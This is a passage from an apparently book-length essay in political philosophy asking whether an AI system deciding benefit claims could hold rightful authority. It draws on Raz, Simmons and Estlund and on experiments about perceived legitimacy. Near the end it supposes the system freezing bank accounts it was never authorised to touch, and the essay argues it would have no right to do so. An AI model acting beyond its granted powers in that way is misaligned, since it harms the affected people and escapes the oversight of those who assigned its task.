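Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found that the same description of AI can improve one attitude to government while worsening another. They showed 1,198 people in the UK three short scenarios, on taxes, welfare benefits and risk assessment in bail decisions. For each scenario, each person read one of five versions, chosen at random. The first version described how officials do the work now, and the second described AI doing routine parts of it and stressed the advantages. The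 other three added a paragraph to the second version, warning that the government would become dependent on the system, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

Stressing the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased people's sense that the country was losing control over important decisions, by 0.36 from 4.14 on a seven-point scale. When a warning followed, the sense of lost control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, and trust fell below its level in the version with human officials. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

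The gain in trust may have little to do with AI. No version described human officials bringing the same benefits, so respondents may have been reacting to the news that services would improve. The fall in perceived control is harder to explain that way, since better service gives people no obvious reason to feel less in control.

Wuttke and colleagues expect a pattern they call "failure by success", in which governments win trust by using AI efficiently and lose it later as the public notices the dangers. Their experiment shows that warnings lower trust among people who read them now. It cannot show that the public will notice the dangers on its own, or that people would react as strongly after years of using a system that worked. A council that surveyed only trust after introducing Assessor could report success while its tenants felt increasingly powerless.

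### A display for people who lost

When people accept a decision that went against their side, political scientists call it losers' consent. It is a demanding test of a procedure because these people can't be accepting the decision just because they like the result. Some experimenters therefore arrange for every participant to lose, as Germann (2022) did in an experiment on citizens' panels reported in *Scaling Up*.

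Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, did the same with an AI system meant to help people understand one another. They recruited 181 Americans online. About half first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. Everyone then voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Before learning the result, about half of each group explored a visual display of other participants. The display showed each participant as a small figure, positioned by how much a language model predicted the person would support the proposal. Users could click on a figure to read about that person's experiences and hear extracts in the person's own voice. On average they explored about four people and listened for six minutes.

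Among people who had not done the interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and their sense of understanding it by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, though that estimate is less certain. The display did not measurably change people's views on the proposals, so they seem to have trusted the decision more without coming to agree with it. It had much less effect on people who had been interviewed, raising their trust by only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. All these figures have wide margins of error because each of the four groups had fewer than 50 people.

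The votes didn't decide anything. Fulay and colleagues had fixed the results in advance so that every participant lost on every proposal, and they chose the figures in the display to match. Participants who wanted the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it and were told it had failed, while opponents were shown the reverse. This was a sensible way to make everyone's experience comparable. It also means that people's sense of understanding the decision rose most sharply on a point they were wrong about, because they thought the crowd had decided.

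Some participants were suspicious of the percentages. One changed their mind after hearing a recording of their own voice, which seemed to prove that the profiles were genuine. They were, but the experimenters had picked which ones each person saw. A council that wanted tenants to accept Assessor's orders could likewise show them true stories from real neighbours, chosen to suit the order.

### Explanations with nothing in them

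The display gave people a good deal to think about. A stricter test would add something that looks like a reason but contains no information. Psychologists call this a "placebic" explanation, after the placebos used in drug trials.

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz approached 120 people at a university photocopier in New York and asked to go first. They gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the favour was small, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty one and 94% when given the real one. When the favour was large, 24% agreed when given either no reason or the empty one, and 42% when given the real one.

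The data do not support the claim, often made in popular accounts, that any "because" will get people to agree. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the small-favour comparison rests on 15 or 16 people per group. Across all the requests, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In 1985 the psychologist Valerie Folkes published similar but not identical experiments that did not reproduce the result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a far weaker claim than the one that made the study famous.

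Results for computers are also mixed. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer had 30 people use a program that recommended food. Some saw no explanation of its choices, some saw an empty one, and some saw a real one. The empty explanation produced about as much trust as the real one. With about ten people in each group, though, the study could have missed quite a large difference.

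*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a larger test, in which participants judged the size of a prediction model's errors. Some also read a language model's explanation of the case in front of them, and others read one written for a different case. Neither explanation helped. Accuracy was 45.0% without an explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one. Average confidence still rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the right explanation and to 3.90 with the wrong one, although the second increase fell just short of statistical significance.

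*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which summarises earlier work, mentions an experiment in which empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. In another, empty explanations made human content moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. People might therefore accept a letter with an empty explanation from a housing officer but not from Assessor.

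Bad explanations don't always increase trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess, with advice from an AI, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who received plausible but bogus explanations were less likely to follow the advice. People can also misplace their trust when they get no explanation. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), users came to trust a program that supposedly judged their writing but gave random answers, because the researchers had presented it as intelligent.

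### The argument from manipulability

These experiments support an argument against treating perceived legitimacy as if it were rightful authority:

1. If a decision-maker's right to decide consisted in perceived legitimacy, anything that raised perceived legitimacy would strengthen the right.
2. An empty explanation can raise perceived legitimacy while the decision-maker, its powers, its record and its decision stay the same.
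3. An empty explanation does not strengthen anyone's right to decide.
4. So the right does not consist in perceived legitimacy.

Experiments can support only step 2, since step 3 is a moral claim. Someone who thinks that belief creates the right could deny step 3 and say that the empty explanation gave Assessor a little more authority. Few people would want to say this about a sentence that tells the tenant nothing. This argument is a small-scale version of Simmons's objection about indoctrination, but it doesn't require ten years of schooling or a tyrant.

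Song answered the indoctrination charge by excluding support that rulers obtain through deceit or manipulation. "Because I have to make copies" is an empty reason but a true one, so a rule against lying would not exclude its effects. Song could still call it manipulation, but that would make the line between manipulation and ordinary persuasion even harder to draw. He could also reply that affirmation is a settled conviction about a whole system of government, and that nobody has shown that one empty sentence can change it. That is a fair point about the existing evidence, since most of these experiments record what people think minutes after reading something.

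How well the evidence supports step 2 depends on what each experiment kept the same. Starke and Lünich changed the decision-maker, so their results don't bear on it. Wuttke and colleagues kept the AI system the same, but their warnings told readers about new drawbacks, which gave them reason to think worse of it. Fulay and colleagues kept the result the same whether or not people saw the display, but the display had content. Empty explanations come closest to adding nothing, but the studies of them mostly measured trust, confidence or compliance, not belief in a right to decide. The argument needs only one good case, and it would be stronger if someone ran the placebic experiment with the questions the last section proposed for Assessor.

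An experiment on Russian voters involved a ruler much more like the Warden. FREE Policy Briefs' *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?* (2026) reports that news of a high turnout increased trust in the government and news of a low one reduced it. The effect came from supporters of the government and people who believed in the integrity of the elections. Their reaction was reasonable, since a high turnout in an honest election would be some sign of public support. But a government can get the same increase in trust by publishing a false figure, which gives it no more right to rule.

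Perceived legitimacy can still be evidence of other things, but it can be raised without changing them, so its value as evidence depends on who has been able to influence it, as with the Warden's approval rating under censorship. Tyler's advice to authorities, which Esaiasson and colleagues quote, is to act "in ways that encourage judgments that they are using just procedures". A ruler could follow that by being fair or by looking fair. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, whom they also quote, warned that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation".

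### When the manipulation is a real improvement

A defender of these measures can object that some of what experimenters add makes a decision more legitimate. People benefit from getting a hearing or learning the reason for an order. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that decision-makers can make people more willing to accept a process by carefully explaining afterwards what they decided behind closed doors. If the reasons are true, people can check them, find mistakes and appeal. On the public justification view, offering people reasons they could accept is a large part of what legitimate power requires. People would then be right to give the better procedure higher ratings.

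This is a good objection to any argument that treats every change in ratings as a trick. It also applies to part of Fulay's result, because participants did hear real people describe their lives. It does not apply to the participants' belief that they understood how the decision was made, or to an explanation written for someone else's case.

An experiment could tell the two apart by varying the good itself separately from its appearance. Suppose Assessor orders three groups of tenants to move. The first group gets only the order. Tenants in the second group may write an objection, but nobody reads it. Tenants in the third may write one too, and an officer reads it and can cancel the order. The second and third groups see the same form and the same wording. All three rate the decision, then learn exactly how the council handled their case and rate it again. The average ratings out of 7 might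 look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Before learning the truth | After learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sham hearing | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Real hearing | 4.0 | 4.3 |

In this example, a sham hearing at first raises ratings by 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 for a real one. The early ratings would therefore be poor evidence that the council had listened to anyone. The later ratings show that tenants do care about a real hearing but could not at first recognise one. If the sham group had stayed at 3.8 after learning the truth, the tenants would seem to value the chance to speak even when nobody listens. People could still debate whether that chance is worth having, but the tenants' rating would no longer depend on their being fooled.

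The experimenters would have to keep the outcomes of hearings from distorting the comparison. Real hearings will sometimes cancel an order, and the tenants who benefit will rate the procedure more highly for that reason alone. One solution is to have independent reviewers examine every case beforehand and to compare ratings only among tenants whose orders were correct. Counting how many wrong orders each procedure corrected would measure the value of the hearing without asking anyone's opinion. It would be wrong for a council to run sham hearings about people's homes, but it could try them on something minor, such as parking spaces, and explain the deception afterwards.

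The same method can be used to test reasons. Tenants could receive a true reason, an empty one or one taken from another tenant's file, and then try to say what they would have to change to get a different decision. Only the true reason should help them do this. If all three raised acceptance equally, the council could not use acceptance to judge whether its reasons were any good.

Even a result that favoured real hearings would not show that a fair procedure gives someone the right to decide. Suppose an impostor took over the housing office, listened carefully to every tenant and gave each one honest reasons. His decisions might be fairer than those of the official he had displaced, and tenants who knew all this might even rate them higher. On Raz's service view, the hearings could count in his favour if they helped him give tenants better directions. On the equal say view, they would not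 be enough, because he could still be the only one with a vote.

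## Good results as evidence of a right to rule

The impostor in the housing office could stop defending his hearings and point to his results. Since he took over, families have waited half as long for a flat and the roofs have stopped leaking. Unelected rulers often defend themselves this way, and political scientists call a claim to rule based on good results "performance legitimacy". The phrase covers both the claim that good results lead people to believe a ruler has a right to rule and the claim that good results give him that right.

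### Results and belief in legitimacy

In *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), Lipset, whose definition of legitimacy Simmons criticised, compared countries during the Depression of the 1930s. Governments almost everywhere became less effective, by which he meant that they did less of what most people, and powerful groups such as the army, expected of them. Democracy survived in Britain and the United States, where most people already thought the system rightful, and collapsed in Germany and Austria, where many never had. Lipset concluded that belief in its legitimacy can sustain a system through bad years, and that people may come to see a system as legitimate if it stays effective for several generations.

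The political scientist Samuel Huntington, in *The Third Wave* (1991), thought that dictators can rarely rely on good results for long. Voters in a democracy can blame a slump on the government, vote it out and keep the system. A ruler whose only claim to power is his results loses that claim when they fade. Success can hurt him too, since a junta that seized power to defeat an insurgency loses its reason for ruling once it has won. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao found a similar weakness in China, where he thinks the state has justified itself by performance since ancient kings first claimed the mandate of heaven. People can easily check a concrete promise such as economic growth, so a government that depends on such promises is in trouble as soon as it breaks them.

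These are interpretations of national histories, and the countries differed in many ways besides their governments' results. Surveys add some support, showing for example that Chinese people grew more satisfied with their township governments. But those surveys measured only satisfaction, and Levi concluded that good services do not fully explain belief in a government's legitimacy. The evidence that good results increase satisfaction is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make people believe in a ruler's right to rule.

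If good results give a ruler the right to rule, however, his people's opinion of his record does not affect that right. A competent Warden would have it even if everyone mistakenly thought he was incompetent.

### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account on which results could have this effect. He called it the service conception because it holds that an authority's job is to serve the people under it. He set it out in three theses, which a dispute over a late delivery can illustrate. Two traders ask an arbitrator to decide who should bear the loss.

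The dependence thesis says that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. For example, an arbitrator in a dispute over a delay should consider the contract and the cause of the delay, not whether his ruling will please a relative.

The pre-emption thesis says that a legitimate directive replaces some of those reasons rather than adding to them. The losing trader can't decide that the contract outweighs the arbitrator's ruling, because the arbitrator has already taken the contract into account. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do* quotes Raz's explanation that the decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even a legitimate authority can't rightfully order just anything, so its directives don't replace every reason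 a person has.

The normal justification thesis says when someone has this kind of authority. The usual way to show that *A* has authority over *B* is to show that

P(*B* does what her reasons require, if she treats *A*'s directives as binding) > P(*B* does what her reasons require, if she relies on her own judgement)

The relevant reasons are those *B* has independently of *A*'s directives. How well *B* acts on those reasons by following the directives depends on her as well as on *A*, since she has to understand them and carry them out. A ruler who makes perfect decisions but announces them in letters nobody can follow may have no authority under this test.

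The inequality helps explain why a directive has to replace a person's own judgement. Suppose the shopkeeper is right 80% of the time about whether a food is safe to sell, and the Warden's food inspectors are right 96% of the time. If she follows them only when she agrees with them, she will do what she would have done without them, and be right 80% of the time. She benefits from their knowledge only if she sometimes follows an order that seems wrong to her. For the same reason, an authority's mistakes can bind people. If directives were binding only when correct, everyone would have to work out for themselves which ones were.

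An authority can meet the test by knowing more than the people it directs, by being less biased, or by being able to coordinate them, as when it settles which side of the road to drive on. Coordination works only if most people go along, so a ruler needs some de facto authority before he can offer it. Obedience therefore plays a role in Raz's account that it didn't play in the arguments from acquiescence, because it can help a ruler serve people.

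The test applies separately to each person and each subject, so a government may have authority over one citizen but not another, or over only part of a citizen's life. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz gave the example of an expert pharmacologist, who might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. The Warden may have authority over the shopkeeper on food safety but not on how to price her bread, which she understands better than he does.

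Raz later modified the account in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). One of its requirements, which Kirby calls the independence condition in *The Service Conception*, limits authority to matters on which getting things right is more important than deciding for oneself. A computer program might choose happier marriages than people choose for themselves, but that would not give it authority over whom they marry. The condition does not rule out authority over taxes in the same way, because nobody has a similar interest in working out their own tax bill.

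Under Raz's account, records of performance, unlike opinion polls, are thus direct evidence of a right to rule. But the record has to show whether the shopkeeper would have acted better on her own reasons by following the Warden or by ignoring him, and economic growth of 5% doesn't show that.

### Five hundred fewer errors

In an invented example, a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year. A panel of independent experts later reviews the same claims with complete records and finds that the officials got 900 wrong, or 9%. An AI system decides the claims from the same files the officials had and gets 400 wrong, or 4%. Assuming for now that the panel is always right, the AI system makes 500 fewer errors than the officials.

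On Raz's account, this is good evidence that the system could have authority over the officials. Their job gives them a reason to pay people what the law entitles them to, and on average they would do this better by accepting the system's decisions than by making their own. It is much weaker evidence that the system could have authority over claimants. The test for a claimant is whether she would do better by following the system than by relying on her own judgement, and neither error rate measures her judgement. If claimants who worked out their own entitlement would be wrong 15% of the time, the officials and the system would both pass this test. A retired welfare lawyer who is wrong 2% of the time might not be bound by either.

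The average also hides differences between kinds of claim. Suppose 1,000 of the claimants have irregular earnings, like the casual workers whom Robodebt's averaging misjudged:

| Claims | Number | Officials' errors | AI system's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular earnings | 9,000 | 720 (8%) | 180 (2%) |
| Irregular earnings | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 220 (22%) |
| All | 10,000 | 900 (9%) | 400 (4%) |

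For people with regular earnings, the case for the system is very strong. For people with irregular earnings, the officials do better, which a reviewer who looked only at the bottom row would miss. On Raz's account, the office could give the system authority over claims from people with regular earnings and leave the other group's claims with the officials. That arrangement would produce 180 + 180 = 360 errors, 40 fewer than the system makes alone.

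The 500 is also a net figure, because the officials may have been right about some of the 400 claims the system gets wrong. The number could be anywhere from zero, if the officials got all of those claims wrong too, to 400. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, they would overlap on about 36 claims (9% × 4% × 10,000), so the system would correct about 864 of the officials' errors and make about 364 new ones. Raz could accept this, because his test concerns how likely a person is to do better by following an authority, and a generally reliable authority can bind her even when it errs in her case. But a claimant who loses her benefit to a new error is unlikely to find much comfort in the average, and she would have good reason to want an appeal.

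Raz would therefore ask for error rates for each group of claimants, a comparison with what claimants could work out themselves, and evidence that they can follow the system's decisions. He would also ask what the system relies on. If its low error rate came partly from guesses based on people's postcodes, it would be hard to say that its decisions were based on the claimants' own reasons, as the dependence thesis requires.

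### Simmons on useful services

Simmons would put all of this evidence under justification. He thinks that showing an authority is justified and showing it is legitimate take different arguments, and he lists Raz among the philosophers who use the same argument for both. Simmons describes justification as a reply to possible objections, which may be comparative, such as that another arrangement would work better, or noncomparative, such as that the arrangement violates people's rights. The 500 fewer errors count as a reply to the comparative objection that the old officials did the job better, but not to an objection that the system reads claimants' private messages, even if reading them is what makes it accurate.

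Simmons mainly argues that providing a good service doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on unwilling people. A business can't bill someone who never dealt with it, even if it is efficient, generous and useful and treats all its clients perfectly. He grants that states do many things that businesses don't, such as suppressing violence and enforcing rights, but denies that this gives them a right to make unwilling people take part.

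If accuracy gave a right to decide, a neighbouring country's benefits system that errs on only 2% of claims would have more right to decide the shopkeeper's case than her own country's system. Simmons argues more generally that a duty to support just institutions can't bind a person to one in particular. It would require her to support every just state, and perhaps to pay her taxes to a needier one abroad.

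Raz has a partial answer. The shopkeeper's own office won't act on the neighbour's decision to pay her, so she would gain nothing by treating that decision as binding. An authority that people follow, and that controls the relevant money, can often serve them when a better-informed outsider can't. But this explains why her own office matters only in cases that depend on its effective power. If the neighbour published better rules on storing meat, Raz's account might give those rules authority over her, even if no one in the neighbouring government had heard of her. He could accept this result.

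A natural objection to Simmons is that the separation is artificial, because a state's virtues consist largely in how it treats its subjects. A benefits system, for example, is good because it pays people correctly. He replies that a state can be good on balance while neglecting or mistreating some of its people, and that even benefiting everyone would not give it the right to command them. Similarly, a neighbour who weeds the shopkeeper's garden without asking does not gain the right to tell her what to plant.

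Kant's argument is harder to answer. Simmons reports him as holding that people's rights can't be secure outside a state, so a person who refuses to join one wrongs those around her just by living among them. Simmons answers that if the others already have a secure society, one peaceful refuser who respects their rights is a minor threat, surely less than criminals within the society or hostile states outside it. He adds that Kant never explains why a duty to enter some civil society should become a duty to obey the particular one a person lives in. This reply works well for a single refuser but less well for a benefits fund that everyone pays into, which could not survive if each claimant chose her own adjudicator. Simmons accepts this consequence, at least for states. He thinks that if an institution would fail unless it coerced people who merely decline to take part, that is an argument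 that it has no right to coerce them, a conclusion many readers will find unacceptable.

The case for consent is stronger for benefits than for taxes, since claimants apply to the office. Simmons would ask whether the office told applicants on the form that an AI system would decide, and whether they could choose an official instead without losing money. The system could then have authority over only those who agreed, because on his account a state may be fully legitimate for one subject and not at all for another.

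Results still matter to him because they affect whether consent is binding. He reads Locke as holding that consent doesn't bind people to an arrangement that is immoral or that leaves them worse off than having none. A system as bad as Robodebt could therefore lack authority even over people who had knowingly consented to it. On this reading, good results may be necessary for a right to rule, but they can't replace consent.

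According to the Minnesota Law Review's summary of his article, Raz addressed the related complaint that his account misses a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, and considered whether consent or membership of a community might supply one. Raz and Simmons disagree about whether authority concerns only what a person has most reason to do, or also what somebody else may demand of her. An investor may do much better by following her broker's instructions exactly. If she ignores them she is foolish, but she hasn't wronged the broker. Anyone who thinks that a tax evader wrongs her fellow citizens, rather than just acting unwisely, needs more than the normal justification thesis to explain why.

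### Estlund on experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority*, the American philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues that knowing best does not by itself give someone the right to rule, so even a system that was always right would need some other basis for its power to decide. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and writes, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His example is medicine, where we defer to doctors because they know more than we do, but their right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent.

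Estlund also used the argument in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, published in Cato Unbound (2006), over whether better-informed people, such as economists, should have more say than other voters. Estlund did not deny that some people know more, but he said that their authority did not follow from their knowledge without a further premise.

Philosophers call rule by those who know best epistocracy, and Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, defines it in this way. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument for it in four steps:

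1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If political questions have true answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

Many democrats deny the first or second step, saying that politics is a matter of preference or that political knowledge is spread evenly through the population. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and attacks the third step. He asks the reader to suppose that one religion is true and that its followers therefore know best what the law should be. People who doubt that religion would still have a reasonable complaint if its priests ruled them. Estlund argues that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, that would not make it permissible to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

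Estlund proposes instead that a justification of political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. A view can qualify without being true, but some views don't qualify. For example, a person who thinks his race should rule the others can't defeat a justification by rejecting it. This is close to the public justification view, and Estlund credits Rawls for much of it.

The benefit claims show that the objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. Whether a claimant earned more than the limit in March is largely arithmetic, and no qualified point of view offers much reason to reject a correct sum. Other questions depend on judgement, such as whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple, or whether a mother who turned down night shifts was available for work. If the expert panel settled these using its own judgement, the system's 4% is the rate at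 which it disagrees with that panel. A claimant can reasonably reject the panel's idea of a couple, and learning that the system applies it consistently won't change her mind.

Accuracy still matters in Estlund's theory. If only fairness mattered, he argues, a country could replace elections with coin flips, which are cheaper and leave everyone equally powerless to affect the outcome. People want a procedure that does better than chance. His model is the jury trial. A properly conducted trial morally obliges the jailer to hold a convicted defendant, and other people to leave an acquitted one alone, even when the verdict is wrong. It does so partly because testimony and cross-examination tend to lead to correct verdicts. In this theory, which Estlund calls epistemic proceduralism, the law binds people because it comes from a procedure that they can't reasonably reject and that tends to get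 things right.

He applies this to a tax law that charges him more than is just. If a working democracy passed the law after open debate, he thinks he should pay, within limits, even if he is right that it is unjust. Raz's test seems to give a different answer whenever a citizen would do better by relying on her own judgement. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* similarly argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture when a democracy has legitimate authority.

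For Estlund, the system's 500 fewer errors are a reason for an acceptable procedure to choose it, but they don't give it authority by themselves. A parliament could cite them when deciding whether to hand the claims over. If it did, the law giving the system that job would make its decisions binding on claimants, much as a jury's verdict is. Without such a law, even its correct decisions would not be binding.

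### Replies to Estlund

Caplan objected that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists would. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed, but said he had never denied that there can be legitimate bosses. He thinks "What makes you boss?" is a real question that can sometimes have a satisfactory answer. One difference he sees is that people who lose one vote under majority rule may win the next, whereas an epistocracy formally and permanently subjects some people to others.

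Landa and Pevnick (2019), who quote this argument, reply that it fits direct democracy much better than representative government. Citizens of a representative democracy don't vote on most laws, and they live under the decisions of a few hundred people who hold far more power than they do. This weakens the contrast between elected legislators and appointed experts, though voters can still replace the legislators. Rule by an AI system with no fixed term would look more like the permanent rule Estlund objects to, unless somebody could remove the system.

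Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports that Jason Brennan, an American philosopher who defends epistocracy, accepts that expertise is not a sufficient reason to hold power over others. He argues instead that incompetence can be a reason not to hold it. In his view, people have a claim against being subjected to decisions by the ignorant or irrational, so a state may exclude incompetent voters without claiming that the rest have a special right to rule.

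In the benefits office, this argument could be a good reason to take the claims away from officials who err on 9% of them, but it would not establish who should decide them instead. The candidates include the AI system, better-trained officials, and the same officials with a computer that checks their sums. Brennan can reply that somebody has to decide the claims, and that the most competent remaining candidate is the obvious choice. That is probably right as advice to whoever does the choosing, but it assumes that someone is entitled to choose.

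Critics also say that Estlund's standard may be too strict for democracy. Many sensible people doubt that voters tend to get things right, and if their doubts are qualified, elections fail the standard too. Estlund's answer depends on which views are disqualified, but he leaves that list open in the opening chapter of his book, which makes the theory hard to apply to new cases. For example, someone might object to an AI judge because it has no soul. Whether the system could ever have authority over her would depend on whether her objection is a qualified religious view or an unreasonable prejudice.

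### Tests of AI systems as judges and forecasters

Evidence about AI bears on Raz's test only if it compares a system's decisions with a standard of correctness and with human decisions on the same cases. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, in *Judge AI* (2025), came close to this for judges. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite.

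A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on a more technical question about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 federal judges from the original experiment did so 52% of the time. This resembles the 4% and 9% in the benefits example, with a far bigger gap. But the researchers thought the legal question had a clear answer, and many real cases don't have one. Some judges may also have departed from the rule because they thought it gave an unfair result. If the law allows judges some room for fairness, part of their apparent error rate could be good judgement. Under the dependence thesis, the argument would then be about which reasons apply to the parties, and counting correct answers would not settle it.

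Forecasting avoids this problem, since forecasts can be checked against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well people and language models estimate the probabilities of future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported that the best language model scored 0.101 after adjusting for question difficulty, while superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.081. Based on the trend so far, it projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028.

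Superforecasters are harder to match than the ministers or officials an AI system might replace, so a model that nearly matches them may well predict better than a cabinet. But prediction is only part of governing. A model might correctly forecast that closing a mine will put 2,000 people out of work and cut lung disease by a third, and the country would still have to decide whether to close it. In Raz's terms, a good forecast is a reason to believe something. The shopkeeper's broker may have that kind of authority about share prices without any right to spend her money.

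Being good at a task also doesn't show that a system will do only that task. A test of judging or forecasting scores only the system's answers, so it wouldn't detect anything else the system did along the way.

If the benefits system, while deciding its 10,000 claims, also froze the bank accounts of 100 people it suspected of fraud, and 95 of them were fraudsters, its error rate on the claims would still be 4%. Nobody had given it power over bank accounts, so Simmons and Estlund would both say it had no right to freeze any of them, including those of the 95 fraudsters. Raz's test could conceivably be met for freezing accounts too, but the office's evidence concerned claims. The office would need separate evidence that account holders do better under the system's orders, and the banks would need a reason to follow those orders.

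### What the record would have to contain

Counts of correct answers rarely describe the whole human authority that an AI system would replace. The federal judges in Posner and Saran's comparisons were taking part in an exercise, with no parties in front of them and no appeal to follow. A real benefits office has a tribunal that corrects some of its errors. Suppose the tribunal eventually reverses 600 of the officials' 900 errors, leaving 300. If the government introduces the AI system and abolishes appeals to save money, 400 errors remain. The public would be left with more wrong decisions, even though the system makes fewer errors than the officials. A fair comparison therefore covers each arrangement as a whole, including appeals and how long people wait for a correction.

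Another gap is whether the results are ones that the affected people would endorse. Suppose the officials' 900 errors consist of 300 wrongful refusals and 600 payments to people who were not entitled, and the system's 400 consist of 350 wrongful refusals and 50 wrongful payments. The total has fallen by 500, but 50 more people have gone without money they were owed. Let *w* be how many times worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment. The system does less harm overall only if

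350*w* + 50 < 300*w* + 600

which holds when *w* is below 11. A finance ministry would probably set *w* near 1. Someone who has had to choose between rent and food might set it at 20, and would then prefer the officials. Raz's account makes this more than a matter of taste, because the authority has to serve the reasons of the people it directs. Those reasons aren't the same as the ministry's budget targets, and what claimants say about the weight of each error is evidence of what they are.

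Claimants also need some way to check the record. Kirby asks whether Raz's account tacitly requires that people under an authority reliably believe it meets the other conditions. If it does, a system that is better than the officials would have no authority over claimants who have no good grounds for thinking so. Without this requirement, such a system could have authority that nobody had reason to recognise. Many of Robodebt's victims trusted a demand they couldn't check, and the requirement would at least explain why their trust was not enough.

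A modest audit could supply those grounds. If independent reviewers drew 500 of the 10,000 claims at random, they should find about 20 errors if the system's true error rate is 4%, and about 45 if it is as bad as the officials' 9%. Chance would seldom make one rate look like the other. The reviewers, not the office, would have to draw the sample and keep the files, or the audit would be open to the same suspicion as a poll in a censored country.

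People with irregular earnings would learn almost nothing from the same audit. Only about 50 of the 500 claims would be theirs, and the reviewers would expect about 11 errors among them at the system's 22% rate and about 9 at the officials' 18%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To find out whether the system serves these claimants worse, the reviewers would have to examine nearly all 1,000 of their claims, and the office would have to publish the result for that group separately.

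## How an office was conferred and who answers for it

An audit could show that the benefits office's AI system makes fewer errors than the officials, but not who gave it the job. Estlund thought a law could make the system's decisions binding, much as a jury's verdict is. To find out whether such a law exists, someone has to read constitutions, statutes, letters of appointment, court rulings and the rules for removing people from office. Lawyers use these records to establish legal legitimacy, and some accounts of rightful authority depend on them too.

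### Theories that depend on the records

Raz's service view depends little on how officials got their jobs. If the Warden's food inspectors had bribed their way in but still gave shopkeepers better directions than the shopkeepers could work out for themselves, they could pass his test. Simmons's account requires a record showing that each person consented, which few governments keep. On other accounts, the right to rule depends partly on how the ruler got the office.

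Documents can settle only part of Rawls's test of public justification. They can show whether the Warden's council followed the constitution when it appointed him, but not whether reasonable citizens could accept the constitution's essentials, such as its main institutions and basic rights. If the constitution reserves the office for one family, citizens who regard one another as equals would have good reason to reject that arrangement, even if his appointment was properly documented.

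In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano argues that because people's interests conflict, and everyone tends to judge what is fair from the standpoint of their own life, a society must treat people as equals in a way they can all see. Giving each of them an equal say in making the law does this even when they disagree about what the law should be. A citizen who ignores a democratic law because she thinks it mistaken is treating her judgement as worth more than her neighbours'. The shopkeeper doesn't do this when she ignores the Warden's laws, because her neighbours had no say in them either. The argument also no longer applies if a majority takes the vote away from a minority.

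In *Rule Over None* (2014), Kolodny objects to social inferiority. A subject ranks below even a competent ruler, just as a servant ranks below even a kind master. If citizens have an equal opportunity to influence political decisions, none of them ranks above the others in this way. On his view, the relevant records would show who could vote, who could stand for office, and whether voters could remove the people they chose.

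It is less obvious how this applies to computers, since Kolodny is concerned with people's standing relative to other people. Perhaps nobody is inferior to a program, but people decide what a benefits system counts as income, and people can change that rule or switch the system off. A claimant may well rank below them, and she can't tell whether she does unless she knows who they are.

Neither philosopher requires voters to choose every official. Under democratic authorisation, voters elect a legislature, which creates an office by statute, and a minister appoints somebody to fill it. Each step produces a document, and a failure at any step can leave the official without a mandate.

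### Judges and central bankers

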